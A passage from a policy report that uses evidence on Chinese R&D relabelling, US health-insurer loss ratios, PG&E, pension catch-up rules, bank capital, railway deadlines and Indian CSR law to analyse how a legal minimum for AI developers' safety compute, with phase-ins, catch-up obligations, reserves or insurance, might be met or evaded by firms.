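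Chinese accounting rules helped Chen and colleagues spot relabelling. Firms record research as part of their administrative expenses, alongside office salaries, travel and equipment. At the threshold, administrative expenses other than research dropped sharply. A firm that was only doing more research would have no reason to cut those expenses at that point. For large firms, the drop was 0.8% of sales, or about a quarter of the research they needed to report.

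That drop alone doesn't prove relabelling, since a firm might actually move money from travel to research, or start to record research more carefully. So Chen and colleagues built a model of a firm that can invest, relabel or do both, and fitted it to the data on large firms. They estimate that relabelling made up 24.2% of the research that participating firms reported. The share was 4.3% for a firm at the tenth percentile and 42.3% for one at the ninetieth. The results barely changed when they assumed that a quarter of the drop was genuine.

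Real research rose as well, by 16.4% for the median participant. Combining this with the average relabelled share gives a rough picture of a typical firm, although it mixes a median with a mean. For every 100 yuan the programme required, the firm would have spent about 65 on research without it. Under the programme, the firm spent about 76 on real research and relabelled other expenses to make up the remaining 24. Relabelling therefore accounted for about 70% of the apparent increase, compared with 24.2% of the total.

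The example developer has to close a $2.8bn gap. In the same proportions, it would add about $0.9bn of real safety compute and relabel $1.9bn. This is probably too pessimistic. In the model, a firm can easily overstate its research by a little, but overstating it by more quickly gets harder, and $1.9bn would be 49% of the developer's $4bn requirement. Nine in ten Chinese participants relabelled a smaller share than that. If the developer relabelled 24.2% of the requirement, or about $1bn, its real safety compute would rise from $1.2bn to $3bn.

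China's programme was voluntary, which probably kept relabelling down. In 2011, about half of the large firms within reach of the threshold stayed out. Participants were 13.5% more productive and could expand their research at lower cost. Firms with few good research opportunities relabelled the most. AI developers could not opt out of a legal minimum, so it would also apply to those with the fewest ideas for using the money.

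Auditing should be easier in AI, because there are so few developers. Every firm that applied to InnoCom had to pass a special audit. Chen and colleagues compared InnoCom with an ordinary tax credit open to all firms, which would leave auditors less time for each firm. If firms relabelled 24% of their research under both policies, the credit would cost the government about 65% more tax revenue per unit of extra research. An AI regulator could give each of perhaps five companies far more attention than a Chinese tax office could give a manufacturer. But it would have to judge work that serves both safety and sales, which is harder than spotting a travel bill claimed as research.

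A larger reward for meeting a spending minimum can also encourage relabelling. In simulations with a 6% threshold, cutting the preferential tax rate from 21% to 10% increased real research but raised the relabelled share by almost 10 percentage points. A very large fine for missing a safety floor would presumably also give developers more reason both to do the work and to stretch the definition of safety spending.

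### American health insurers: a minimum that raised costs

A firm can also meet a minimum honestly by paying more for the same thing. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform, set a minimum medical loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer spends on medical claims. Since 2011 the minimum has been 80% for individual and small-group policies and 85% for large groups. An insurer that collects $100 in individual premiums and pays $79 in claims must send its customers $1.

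The rule's supporters hoped it would lower premiums, but an insurer can reach 80% by charging less or by paying out more. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018), in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, explain why the rule favours paying out more. Suppose the insurer at $79 spends $1 on tougher bargaining with hospitals and saves $2 in claims. Because it is below the minimum, it has to refund the whole $2 to customers, so it ends up $1 worse off.

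To test this, Cicala and colleagues compared insurers that had usually been below the minimum before the law with those that had not, using records from 2005 to 2013. In the individual market, the ratios of the low-spending insurers rose by 7.3 percentage points relative to the others, closing nearly all of their average gap of about 8 points. Their claims per customer rose by 6.8% on average, and by about 11% in the third year. In one version of the analysis premiums dipped at first, but there was no clear effect by the third year. In the group market, where fewer insurers were below the minimum, claims rose by about 2%, though that estimate is imprecise.

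Other parts of the reform took effect at about the same time, including a right for young adults to stay on their parents' policies until 26. Cicala and colleagues checked whether new, sicker customers could explain the higher claims. Even if the low-spending insurers had gained 20% more customers, the newcomers would have had to cost 42% more than existing customers to explain the increase, which seems unlikely. The study can't rule out a change that affected all insurers equally.

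Insurers did little relabelling to meet the minimum. They could count certain spending on the quality of care towards it, and the American Economic Association's *Capping health insurers' profit margins* (2019) describes early lobbying to include items such as nurses' hotlines. But quality spending was only about 1% of premiums, and all the permitted adjustments together raised the ratios of insurers that owed refunds by only about 2 points more than those of other insurers. Medical claims are harder to invent than research expenses because they are invoiced payments to outsiders, and they are also easy to increase.

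Some of the extra claims money may have gone on more generous coverage and some on higher prices for the same treatment, so it was not necessarily wasted. Cicala and colleagues could not separate the two. Marone told the American Economic Association that customers probably paid less out of pocket as a result.

An AI developer under a floor measured in dollars would have a similar reason not to economise. If it found a way to run its safety tests for half the price, it would have to spend the savings on other safety work. That could improve safety if there were more good work to buy, but the firm would also lose its reason to bargain with contractors or cloud providers. A floor measured in computing operations would remove the incentive to pay high prices, but would reward wasteful experiments instead. The law also limits electricity companies' margins over their costs, and regulators there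 check whether each cost is legitimate. No one did this for insurers, but an AI regulator would have to do it for experiments.

A minimum's effect also depends on how it is enforced. Before the federal rule, 29 states had minimums, but state officials generally checked insurers' forecasts when they approved premiums and did not later compare them with actual results. In the states with minimums of 75% or more for individual policies, over 40% of coverage in 2010 was still in plans that fell short. Insurers responded to the federal rule, which was based on actual spending and required refunds for shortfalls. An AI law that accepted a developer's plan to spend 20% would probably work more like the old state rules.

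A more recent worry is that insurers that own clinics can get around the rule by overpaying them, though the evidence that they do so is only suggestive. Suppose an insurer pays its own clinic $110 for a treatment that others provide for $100. The full $110 counts as medical spending, but $10 of it stays inside the group as profit. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Reports show health insurers skirt medical loss ratio rules* (2025) presents research by consultants at Bailit Health, based on spending totals from five states, as evidence that insurers avoid refunds in this way. Fierce Healthcare's *Experts say vertically integrated insurers, providers may be able to skirt medical loss ratio rules* is more cautious about the same research. It reports a marked rise in 2023 in payments not tied to specific claims, which could be a sign of this practice or of a welcome move away from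 paying doctors for each treatment. Milliman's *Medical loss ratio requirements* (2026) also treats such ownership as a challenge for the rule, but the drug industry's trade association commissioned that study.

An AI developer whose parent company owns a cloud business could likewise buy its safety compute from the parent at an inflated price.

The insurers' rule still has some effect. Insurers owed $1.64bn in refunds in 2024, up from $957.6m the year before, according to Mark Farrah Associates' *A Brief Summary of the 2024 Health Insurance Medical Loss Ratio*. Private Medicare plans face tougher rules. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the insurers, reports that plans missing the 85% spending minimum for three years in a row can't enrol new members, and that this has happened to eight plans since 2020.

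### PG&E: a safety budget that auditors could not agree on

On 9 September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. PG&E is a regulated monopoly. Every three years the state's utility commission decides which of its programmes to approve and how much to allow for them, which determines what customers pay. If PG&E then spends less on maintenance than the commission allowed, it has more money for other uses. An AI developer could gain in much the same way by spending less on safety than a required minimum.

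After the explosion, the commission hired Overland Consulting to compare what PG&E had collected with what it had spent. Insurance Journal (2013) reports that, according to Overland, PG&E did not spend $50m of the money it collected between 1999 and 2010 for its small local gas lines. That is only about $4m a year. PG&E disputed some of the findings and said that in recent years it had spent more than it received.

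The San Bruno pipe that exploded was a larger transmission line, not one of those lines (KPBS, 2013). An earlier Overland report had found that PG&E diverted tens of millions of dollars from maintaining its transmission lines too. In *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, the consulting firm Brattle concludes instead that actual spending on transmission and storage over 12 years equalled or exceeded the approved amounts, and attributes the discrepancy to flaws in the audit and differences in method.

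Overland and Brattle had years of accounts from one company under one regulator, and they could not agree on whether it had spent its budget. That should worry a regulator that relies on a spending floor. Neither analysis shows that more spending would have prevented the explosion. Opponents of PG&E thought it would have, and a brief in the files of the California Public Utilities Commission (2013) accuses managers of cutting maintenance in 2008, 2009 and 2010 and following a "run to failure" policy.

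PG&E's experience also shows that rewarding good results can backfire. The San Francisco Chronicle's *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds* reports that until 2007 managers got bonuses if their crews reported fewer gas leaks. After the bonuses ended, PG&E had to reinspect the whole local system, and the number of serious leaks reported each year rose nearly tenfold. Some of that rise must have come from crews looking harder. An AI developer that paid managers for a low count of safety incidents could expect the same problem, which is one argument for regulating spending as well as results.

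One proposal, in a document filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (2013), would have made the company's shareholders pay $2.25bn for safety improvements instead of a fine to the state. Its sponsor thought the gas system needed about twice that much, but did not propose more because Overland's work suggested that a larger penalty would put safety at risk. Directing penalties into safety work is attractive for AI, since a fine paid to the treasury does not increase safety spending.

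California now checks much more regularly. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission report on how each large energy utility spent the safety money it received in the last funding round, in time for critics to use the report when the company asks for more. Crowe (2021), an outside accounting firm, also examined whether PG&E's wildfire prevention spending matched its approved funding. None of these reports can prove that the money was well spent, but a company that expects one has less room to divert its safety budget quietly. The three-year cycle would be far too slow for AI developers, given how fast Anthropic's spending on compute has grown.

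Work on gas pipes is also easier to judge than AI research, because an inspector can dig up a pipe and see whether the company replaced it, and engineers broadly know which repairs prevent explosions.

### How strong the patterns are

| Pattern | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Firms below the minimum spend more | India, China, insurers | Strong |
| Firms cluster at the minimum | China; India's largest firms | Strong in China, moderate in India |
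| Firms relabel other spending | China, about a quarter of reported research; little among insurers | Strong, but the amount depends on what counts |
| Firms above the minimum cut back | India, in two studies; insurers disputed | Moderate |
| Firms let costs rise to reach the minimum | Insurers | Strong for individual policies, unknown elsewhere |
| Firms leave approved safety money unspent | PG&E | Weak, because the auditors disagree |

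Evidence is mixed on whether health insurers that were already spending more than the minimum cut back. *Health Insurers’ Claims and Premiums Under the Affordable Care Act* (Callaghan, Plummer and Wempe, 2020) found that plans above the minimum also moved towards it. Cicala and colleagues saw very little movement above the minimum when they compared all insurers in 2010 and 2013. The two findings may be compatible, because Callaghan and colleagues looked at year-to-year changes in individual plans, some of which could cancel out across all insurers.

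The risk that a minimum for AI developers becomes a ceiling depends on where legislators set it. A minimum of 20% of research compute would be far above Anthropic's 6%, so there might be no developers already spending more who could cut back. A cautious minimum of 5% would be just below Anthropic's share, and the Indian evidence suggests that developers already spending more might drift down towards it. The other developers would then have to increase their spending by enough to make up for those cuts. In India the increases were large enough, but the ten leading firms had been spending more than the other 45 combined, and the overall increase was much smaller than the increase among the firms the law targeted.

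## What do phase-in periods and catch-up obligations change?

A legislature that sets a minimum for safety spending also has to decide when the full amount is due and what happens when a firm spends too little. These choices can matter as much as the percentage. If a developer's research budget doubles every year, a 20% minimum with each year's amount due a year later results in the same spending as a 10% minimum with no delay.

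### Time to prepare and time to lobby

To close its $2.8bn gap to a 20% floor in one year, the example developer would need staff to design enough useful experiments and software to log them for an auditor. Without these, it would probably run whatever experiments use the most chips. A phase-in period gives the firm time to hire, build tools and raise money. It also lets the regulator test its definition of safety work before billions of dollars depend on it, which is part of the AI Futures Project's case for starting at about 5%.

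A phase-in smooths the work less than one might expect for a fast-growing firm. Suppose the required share rises from 10% to 15% to 20% while research compute doubles each year.

| Year | Research compute | Due at 20% from the start | Due with the phase-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20bn | $4bn | $2bn |
| 2 | $40bn | $8bn | $6bn |
| 3 | $80bn | $16bn | $16bn |

Without a phase-in, the developer has to multiply its safety compute by 3.3 in year one, then double it in each of the next two years. With the phase-in, it multiplies safety compute by 1.7, then 3, then 2.7, so the largest increase comes in year two instead of year one. Growing safety compute at a constant rate would mean multiplying it by about 2.4 every year, with shares of roughly 14%, 17% and 20%. If research compute stayed at $20bn, the shares for constant growth would be about 9%, 13% and 20%. A schedule of 10%, 15% and 20%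 therefore suits a firm that is barely growing, and a phase-in for a fast-growing industry should start closer to its final level.

The phase-in shown in the table also removes $4bn of the $28bn in safety compute, all of it from the first two years. That early compute may be the most valuable, because in Gan's model early safety knowledge lowers the risk in every later month.

Each step in a schedule also gives firms another date to lobby against. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators dropped the audits to address opponents' concerns, more than four years before any developer would have had to pay for one. A distant date may therefore not be enough of a concession to save a requirement, though opponents might have fought an immediate one even harder.

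### How a catch-up obligation works

Under a catch-up obligation, the amount due in a year equals that year's share times that year's base, plus whatever the firm still owes from earlier years:

D = p × B + U

D is the amount due, p the required share, B the base and U the unpaid shortfall. If the law charges interest at rate r, the shortfall grows to U × (1 + r). If the law spreads repayment over n years, each year's bill includes one nth of the shortfall. In the calculations below, B is the research compute the firm budgets at the start of the year.

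Suppose the required share is 10% in year one and 15% in year two, and the example developer changes nothing in year one. It owes 10% of $20bn, or $2bn, but spends $1.2bn, so it is $0.8bn short. The table shows what it owes in year two.

| Research compute in year two | 15% of the base | Shortfall | Amount due | Share of the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles to $40bn | $6bn | $0.8bn | $6.8bn | 17% |
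| Stays at $20bn | $3bn | $0.8bn | $3.8bn | 19% |
| Halves to $10bn | $1.5bn | $0.8bn | $2.3bn | 23% |

The shortfall was 4% of the year-one base. Making it up in year two takes an extra 2% of that year's base if the base has doubled, 4% if it is unchanged and 8% if it has halved. Catch-up is therefore hardest in a slump, when the firm can least afford it, and managers who expect fast growth have a good reason to delay the spending.

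Firms gain more from deferring safety spending if they can do it every year. Suppose the floor is 20% of research compute and the law lets firms meet each year's requirement by the end of the next year. A developer whose research compute doubles every year could comply without ever spending more than 10% of its current research compute on safety, because the requirement it meets each year would be based on the previous year's budget, which was half the size. If its research compute quadrupled every year, about as fast as Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew in the year to mid-2026, it would spend 5%. A law can prevent this by capping how much a firm may defer, for example at a quarter of the year's requirement.

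Despite this weakness, a catch-up obligation greatly reduces the reward for underspending. Instead of keeping the money, a developer that underspends by $2.8bn gains only a year's use of it, worth $280m if the firm pays 10% a year to raise money. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $365m for a violation lasting all year is far too small to deter a firm from keeping $2.8bn, but it would deter a firm from delaying the payment if the chance of being fined were above 77%. However, a year's lead over rivals may be worth much more than 10%, and a firm that expects the legislature to cancel the obligation expects to keep the whole amount.

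The way the law measures the base also affects timing. Using the previous year's research compute stops new safety spending from enlarging the base, but makes the requirement harder to meet in a slump. If research compute halves to $10bn while the base is still $20bn, the developer owes $3.8bn, or 38% of its current research compute. If research compute instead doubles to $40bn, the same $3.8bn is only 9.5%. A three-year average, like the one India uses for profits, has a milder version of the same problem. With research compute of $20bn, $20bn and $10bn, the developer would owe $3.3bn, a third of its current research compute. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the federal FRONTIER Act adds up AI development spending over a rolling 36 months, but only to decide which developers its heavier duties cover. That is a safer use for a long average, because the average doesn't set how much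 a firm owes.

A firm in a slump can bear a safety requirement set in compute more easily than one set in dollars. If customers leave, the example developer still has its fixed commitments, so some chips will stand idle, and the firm can use them for safety research at little extra cost. A catch-up obligation in dollars would require cash.

### Interest, spreading, hardship and credit

The next table shows what the example developer would owe in year two under several adjustments to the same shortfall, as a share of that year's research compute.

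| Catch-up rule | Research compute doubles | No change | Research compute halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full repayment, no interest | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| 10% interest | 17.2% | 19.4% | 23.8% |
| Repayment over four years | 15.5% | 16% | 17% |
| Suspended if the base falls by a quarter or more | 17% | 19% | 15% |
| Shortfall recorded in percentage points | 19% | 19% | 19% |

Ordinary interest would do little to stop the debt from shrinking relative to a research budget that doubles every year. The law would have to charge 100% a year to prevent that, and at that rate a firm whose research compute halved would owe 31%.

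Repaying in instalments helps the developer in a slump but makes deferral even cheaper in a boom. If research compute keeps doubling, the developer pays the last $0.2bn instalment in year five, out of a research budget of $320bn.

A hardship clause is meant to help firms in trouble, but firms can arrange to appear to be in trouble. The example developer could qualify for the clause in the table by relabelling $5bn of its $20bn research compute as work for customers. A trigger based on total compute or revenue would be harder to manipulate. The clause should also postpone the obligation instead of cancelling it, and bar the firm from paying dividends or buying back shares until it has caught up.

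Recording the shortfall in percentage points seems the best of these fixes. A firm that missed 4% of its base one year would owe an extra 4% of its base the next, however large or small the base had become. This works like interest at the growth rate of the firm's own research budget, so growth no longer shrinks the debt relative to that budget. It also fits Gan's model, where safety learning depends on the share of compute rather than the amount. But a shrinking firm never makes up all the missing money. If the developer's research compute halved, it would repay only $0.4bn of the $0.8bn shortfall. This method also works well with spreading repayment over several years, which softens a slump, because growth would no longer shrink the later instalments relative to the budget.

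A law could give credit for early spending. If the example developer spent $2.8bn in year one, $0.8bn more than required, and could subtract the extra from the next year's requirement, it would owe 13% in year two if its research compute doubled, 11% if it stayed the same and 7% if it halved. A credit in dollars therefore protects a firm against a slump but is worth little to one that expects to grow, and growing firms are the ones legislators most want to start early. Recording credits in percentage points would also fix this problem.

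Credits have a drawback because they turn a yearly minimum into an average over several years. A developer that would have spent more than the minimum anyway could save up credits, then cut its safety work below the minimum for a year or two. In India, some of the firms that had spent the most cut back after the law took effect, and credits would give developers a lawful way to cut back further. A cap on how much credits can reduce any one year's required spending would limit these cuts.

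### What firms cut when the bill arrives

US rules for company pensions come closest to the catch-up formula. A firm that promises its workers a set pension must pay into a fund to cover it. The Society of Actuaries' *The Rising Tide of Pension Contributions Post-2008* describes the rules under a 2006 law. Each year a firm paid for newly earned pensions, plus an instalment that would close any gap in the fund within seven years, less a limited credit for past overpayment. Gaps often open when share prices fall, so firms tend to face the largest catch-up bills in bad times, as the example developer does in a slump.

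Rauh (2006), in *Investment and Financing Constraints*, studied how required pension contributions affect a firm's other spending. Firms with underfunded pension plans may also have poor business prospects, which would lead them to invest less anyway. Rauh therefore relied on sharp changes in required payments at certain funding levels under the older rules, which meant that similar firms could owe very different amounts. Capital spending fell as required contributions rose, and it fell most at firms whose credit ratings and similar measures suggested they would struggle to borrow.

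Business Roundtable, which represents the chief executives of large American companies, used this result to argue for relief after the 2008 crash. It put Rauh's estimate at 60 to 70 cents less investment for each extra dollar of required contributions. Multiplying this by the $100bn or more that large companies might owe, it warned that investment could fall by $60bn to $70bn, or 4 to 5% of the national total.

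The multiplication probably overstated the effect. Bakke and Whited (2012) re-examined Rauh's evidence in *Threshold Events and Identification* and found that the result came from a small group of heavily underfunded firms that differed greatly from the rest. Among firms close to the funding thresholds, compulsory contributions had no effect on investment but did affect research, hiring and credit to customers. *Pension funding constraints and corporate expenditures* found that large British companies that paid more into their pension funds paid lower dividends, and that a stricter law in 2004 strengthened the effect of contributions on both dividends and investment.

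These results suggest that an AI developer facing a large catch-up bill would cut other research and hiring, and that a developer already short of money would cut the most. The developer may not need to cut as much as a firm making pension contributions, because those contributions leave the firm, while safety spending pays for the firm's own research. Legislators who want to slow capability research may not mind the cuts, but the cuts could also fall on useful work that the law's definition of safety leaves out, such as protecting customers' data.

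### Meeting a ratio by shrinking

Banks must keep their capital above a set share of their assets, counting risky assets more heavily. A bank with $8bn of capital and $100bn of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 8%. To reach 9%, it can raise $1bn from its owners or cut its risk-weighted assets to about $89bn.

In October 2011, the European Banking Authority told a group of large banks to reach a capital ratio of 9% by the middle of 2012. It had picked the largest banks in each country until they made up at least half of the national banking sector, so a bank of a given size could be included in one country and left out in another. *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2019) used this to match included banks with similar banks that were left out and compare how the two groups changed.

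The banks in the exercise raised their capital ratios by cutting risk-weighted assets and did not raise more capital. They lent less to companies and households, and companies that relied on them grew more slowly. Gropp and colleagues think the reason is debt overhang. When owners put new money into an indebted bank, much of the benefit goes to its creditors, whose loans become safer, so the owners prefer to shrink the bank.

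A spending floor is also a ratio, so an AI developer could meet it by reducing the spending it is measured against. With $1.2bn of safety compute, the example developer would meet a 10% floor if it cut its research compute from $20bn to $12bn. It would probably rather make up the $0.8bn shortfall than lose that much research, but it might well move some research to an affiliate that the law doesn't cover. Reducing covered research becomes more attractive as the required share rises and the time to comply gets shorter.

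The banks in the 2011 exercise had about eight months to comply. Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital that followed the 2008 crisis, allowed much longer. Regulators agreed on it in 2010, and *Bank Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Mosk, 2018) gives 2019 as the year it would take full effect. The minimum for the strictest kind of capital rose in steps from 3.5% of risk-weighted assets in 2013 to 7% in 2019. The 7% included a buffer that banks could use only if they limited payouts such as dividends.

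Most large international banks reached the final level years early, probably because investors compared them on the 2019 standard as soon as regulators announced it. So the long phase-in does not seem to have reduced final compliance, but it may have been longer than large banks needed. The record can't show whether a shorter one would have made them cut lending, as the 2011 exercise did. Bank investors care about capital because it protects their own money. A published final percentage could put similar pressure on AI developers before it becomes mandatory, provided that investors and customers can see the safety share and care about it.

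### When legislators move the deadline

The seven-year pension rule did not last. The Congressional Research Service's *Single-Employer Defined Benefit Pension Plans* explains that relief can let firms assume that their pension promises are smaller or give them longer to close the gap, and Congress has done both. In 2012 it limited how far the interest rate in the calculation could stray from a 25-year average. A pension payment of $100 due in 20 years counts as a debt of $55 at an interest rate of 3%, but only $31 at 6%. Market rates in 2012 were much lower than the long average, so the limit reduced companies' debts on paper without changing their workers' pensions.

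Brookings' *Pension savings in transportation bill may be costly* reports estimates that the 2012 change would cut UPS's required pension contributions in 2013 from $1.6bn to $47m. It also warns that the change moved risk to the federal agency that insures company pensions, which already had a $26bn deficit.

House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Emergency Pension Plan Relief Act Section by Section* lists similar relief in 2014 and 2015, and proposes more because interest rates remained volatile. Groom Law Group's *A Review of the Single Employer Funding Provisions* reports that in 2021 Congress extended the interest rate relief for a third time and permanently lengthened the catch-up period from 7 to 15 years. Firms' existing funding gaps were also spread over a new 15 years. A firm with $100m left to pay on a $700m gap, all due the next year, could now pay about $7m a year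 instead (ignoring interest).

By 2022, pension funds had recovered to their best funding level since 2007, mainly because interest rates rose sharply and shrank their liabilities. Supporters of the relief can say that it got firms through a temporary problem without forcing them to cut investment. But the delay didn't make firms pay more in the end, and if rates had stayed low, workers and the federal insurer would have carried the risk for longer. AI developers that delay safety research may also get lucky if better AI makes the research cheaper, but the public would bear the risk in the meantime.

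Firms also have some influence over how large their shortfall appears. For some years, American pension plans had to estimate their debts twice, once with the government's assumptions and once with their own. Across almost 12,000 plans, debts were about 10% larger under the government's assumptions, and the difference was wider for underfunded plans. An AI law should not leave developers to calculate their own shortfalls.

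American railways missed a deadline that required them to finish a project rather than spend a set amount. In 2008 Congress gave them seven years, until the end of 2015, to install positive train control, which automatically slows or stops a train that the driver isn't operating safely. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 20 of the 29 railways it reviewed expected to finish one to five years late. It recommended that the regulator make a plan to hold railways to continued progress and to collect any extra information needed to do so.

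In May 2015, with the system still not in place, an Amtrak passenger train derailed in Philadelphia, killing eight people and injuring more than 200. Safety experts say the system would have prevented the derailment, according to Transport Topics' *GAO Urges Congress to Allow Rail-Safety Deadline Extension*, which also reports that the big freight railways were pressing Congress for more time. Senator John Thune later told a U.S. Senate (2018) hearing that Congress had acted amid reports that no railway could meet the deadline and that many were considering halting service.

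Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and let railways that had met certain conditions request up to two more years. GAO notes that the regulator had to grant the extension to any railway that qualified. Even with the extra time, GAO found that as many as two thirds of the 29 commuter railways might not have left enough time to finish the work or qualify for an extension. By late September 2018, nine commuter railways were at risk of not qualifying, and GAO reported that only one passenger railway had applied for more time. It also said it was unclear how the regulator planned to punish railways that missed the deadline.

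Even so, the Federal Railroad Administration announced in the last days of 2020 that the system was running on all the track that required it, about 57,500 miles, five years after the original deadline. The extra time alone probably doesn't explain this, because the railways had already had seven years. The second schedule also set conditions that each railway had to meet to get more time, and by 2018 the regulator was publishing quarterly progress reports.

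A phase-in for AI developers would have a similar advantage if it set an enforceable amount for each year, because a regulator could see in year one that a firm was falling behind. But developers could also bargain as the railways did. If all the large developers, perhaps five, missed the required minimum together, an official could hardly stop them all, and a threat to withdraw AI products from California might work much as the threat to stop trains did in Congress.

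An extension is a form of forbearance, since it spares firms that would otherwise have broken the rule. When the legislature grants one, the official record still shows compliance. On paper, UPS owed $47m and could pay it in full. A regulator that reported only how many developers met their legal requirement would miss that the requirement had been relaxed, so it should also publish how each developer's safety share compares with the original schedule.

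### India's rule for unspent money

India dealt with delay by removing unspent money from companies' control. The original law let companies explain a shortfall, often by citing lack of time, instead of spending the missing amount later. Spending the 2% became mandatory in January 2021, according to the *Handbook on Certification of Form CSR-1* (2021) from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI).

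Under the current rules, as described by JICA (2021), Japan's development agency, a company must move unspent money for an ongoing project into a special bank account within 30 days of the end of the financial year. It then has three financial years to spend the money, and whatever remains goes to a fund on a government list. Unspent money that belongs to no ongoing project goes to a listed fund within six months. Under rules reproduced by ICAI, a company that spends more than required can subtract the excess from its requirement for the next three years if its board passes a resolution. Any surplus the projects earn doesn't count toward that excess.

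This answers the old excuse, because a company that needs more time for a project gets it but can't use the cash for anything else while it waits. The rule probably raises the amount companies eventually spend, since the money has to go somewhere by a fixed date, but there is no good measurement of its effect. A payment into a government fund also guarantees only that the money has left the company, not that anyone has used it well.

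Under a similar rule, the example developer would have to move its $0.8bn shortfall into a special account within a month of the end of year one. That would remove most of the financial gain from waiting, because the firm could no longer spend the money on chips for capability research. The firm would still benefit from having its researchers and existing chips work on capabilities in the meantime. A compute floor would also need a price for converting missing chip hours into dollars, because a firm can't save an hour of computing for later. Any money the firm hadn't used after three years would go to outside safety researchers. The field is short of trained people, so they might not be able to spend as much as $0.8bn well. They would also lack access to the developer's most capable models unless the law required the developer to provide it.

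## Would a reserve or capital requirement work better than a spending floor?

India makes companies set aside money they were required to spend but didn't, whereas a reserve requirement would make an AI developer set money aside from the start. Neither a reserve requirement nor a capital requirement pays for safety research, so they can make AI safer only by giving the firm more to lose. The case for them therefore depends on how much a firm's limited wealth distorts its decisions.

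### Harm that a firm can't pay for

Someone who can't pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might owe $100,000 after an accident. That person can lose only $30,000, so they treat the accident like one that would cost $30,000.

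Suppose a court could collect only the example developer's $30bn of cash, and there is a 1% chance that the developer's systems will cause $300bn of harm this year. The expected harm is 0.01 × $300bn = $3bn, but the developer's own expected loss is 0.01 × $30bn = $0.3bn. A $1bn safety programme that cut the risk to 0.5% would prevent $1.5bn of expected harm but save the developer only $0.15bn. A developer that cared only about money would turn it down unless it had at least $200bn to lose.

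This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts treated the $1bn programme as reasonable care, running it would free the firm from the whole 1% risk of losing its assets, not just half of it, and the programme would pay for itself once the firm had $100bn to lose. Shavell proves this result in general. The drawbacks are that victims of a careful firm get nothing and that courts have to know which precautions were reasonable, which is hard in a field this new.

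The $300bn figure is invented, but it falls between two estimates Friedman cites, $125bn for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16tn for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. The example developer could pay about a quarter of the Katrina damage and 0.2% of the pandemic cost. A high share price would help less than it seems to, because a disaster big enough to produce such claims would probably destroy much of the firm's market value.

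### What setting money aside would change

A $4bn reserve would not change this calculation. The example developer already stands to lose all $30bn, and moving $4bn of it into a separate account doesn't raise the total. In the model in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), a minimum asset requirement keeps the poorest parties out of a dangerous activity but doesn't change how much care is taken by those who already have enough. The requirement makes firms more careful only if their owners respond by adding money. If the example developer's owners put in another $20bn, the safety programme would save the firm $0.25bn instead of $0.15bn, which is still far below the programme's cost.

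A reserve can stop a developer from using up the money that victims would claim. The example developer loses $2bn a year and has large fixed commitments, so in a few years there might be much less than $30bn for victims to claim. A firm that is nearly out of cash also has little left to lose, and may be tempted by a risky launch that could save it. If $4bn is held where the firm can't spend it, the owners still have $4bn at stake, and victims needn't compete for it with other creditors such as chip suppliers and landlords.

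A reserve cannot compensate anyone for a catastrophe that nobody survives, and the prospect of losing $4bn would hardly matter to managers who expected to die too. The money also cannot pay for prevention while it is held in reserve, whereas the firm would have bought $2.8bn of extra safety compute every year under the 20% floor. But the reserve is much cheaper. If the firm pays 10% a year to raise money and the reserve earns 4%, holding $4bn costs $240m a year, about a twelfth of the extra spending needed to meet the floor.

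Lawmakers would also struggle to choose the amount. In the example, a 1% chance of $300bn in harm gives an expected harm of $3bn, but nobody has the loss history to say whether 1% is right. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars in losses but has expected losses of only about $100,000. A rule that required $2m of assets would exclude owners who would willingly have paid for the expected harm. For this reason, the best requirement in Shavell's later model is always below the full harm. Firms can raise money more easily than individuals, though, so a high requirement would shut out fewer of them.

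A fixed reserve also costs a careful firm as much as a careless one. To avoid this, somebody has to judge how risky each firm is and charge it accordingly. Who does this depends on the form of financial guarantee.

### Who holds the money

The table compares ways to provide $4bn of protection. It omits a firm's bare promise to pay, which some American states have accepted from coal companies, because nobody holds any money to back it.

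| Form | Who holds the money | When it pays | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segregated cash | A bank or trustee | When an event named in the law happens | About $240m |
| Owners' capital | The firm, which can spend it | Whenever the firm makes a loss | The extra return owners expect over lenders |
| Surety bond | An insurer | When the firm fails and leaves a cost behind | A premium, higher for weak firms |
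| Liability insurance | An insurer | When the firm owes money to victims | A premium, higher for careless firms if the insurer can identify them |
| Catastrophe bond | A separate legal entity, using investors' money | When a defined disaster happens | $400m to $560m at the prices proposed for AI |
| Pooled industry fund | Other firms in the industry | When one firm can't pay | Little until there is an accident |

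An insurer has its own money at risk, which gives it a reason to inspect the firm. But judgment-proof firms buy too little insurance. If the example developer insured itself against the full $300bn, nine tenths of the premium would cover losses it would not otherwise have to pay. So a government that wants developers to be insured would probably have to require it.

Suppose the law requires assets and insurance together worth $100bn. If the insurer can see how careful the developer is, the premium reflects the risk, and the developer's expected cost rises from $0.3bn to $1bn. The safety programme would then save it $0.5bn, and would break even if the requirement were $200bn. If the insurer can't see how careful the developer is, the premium stays the same whatever the developer does. After paying about $0.7bn for cover, the developer has only $29.3bn left to lose, so it has slightly less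 reason to take care than without insurance. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance beats an asset requirement when insurers can observe care, and may do worse when they can't.

Insurers, like the auditors of a spending floor, would have to judge whether a project called safety research makes anything safer, but they would lose their own money if they judged badly.

### Texas oil wells

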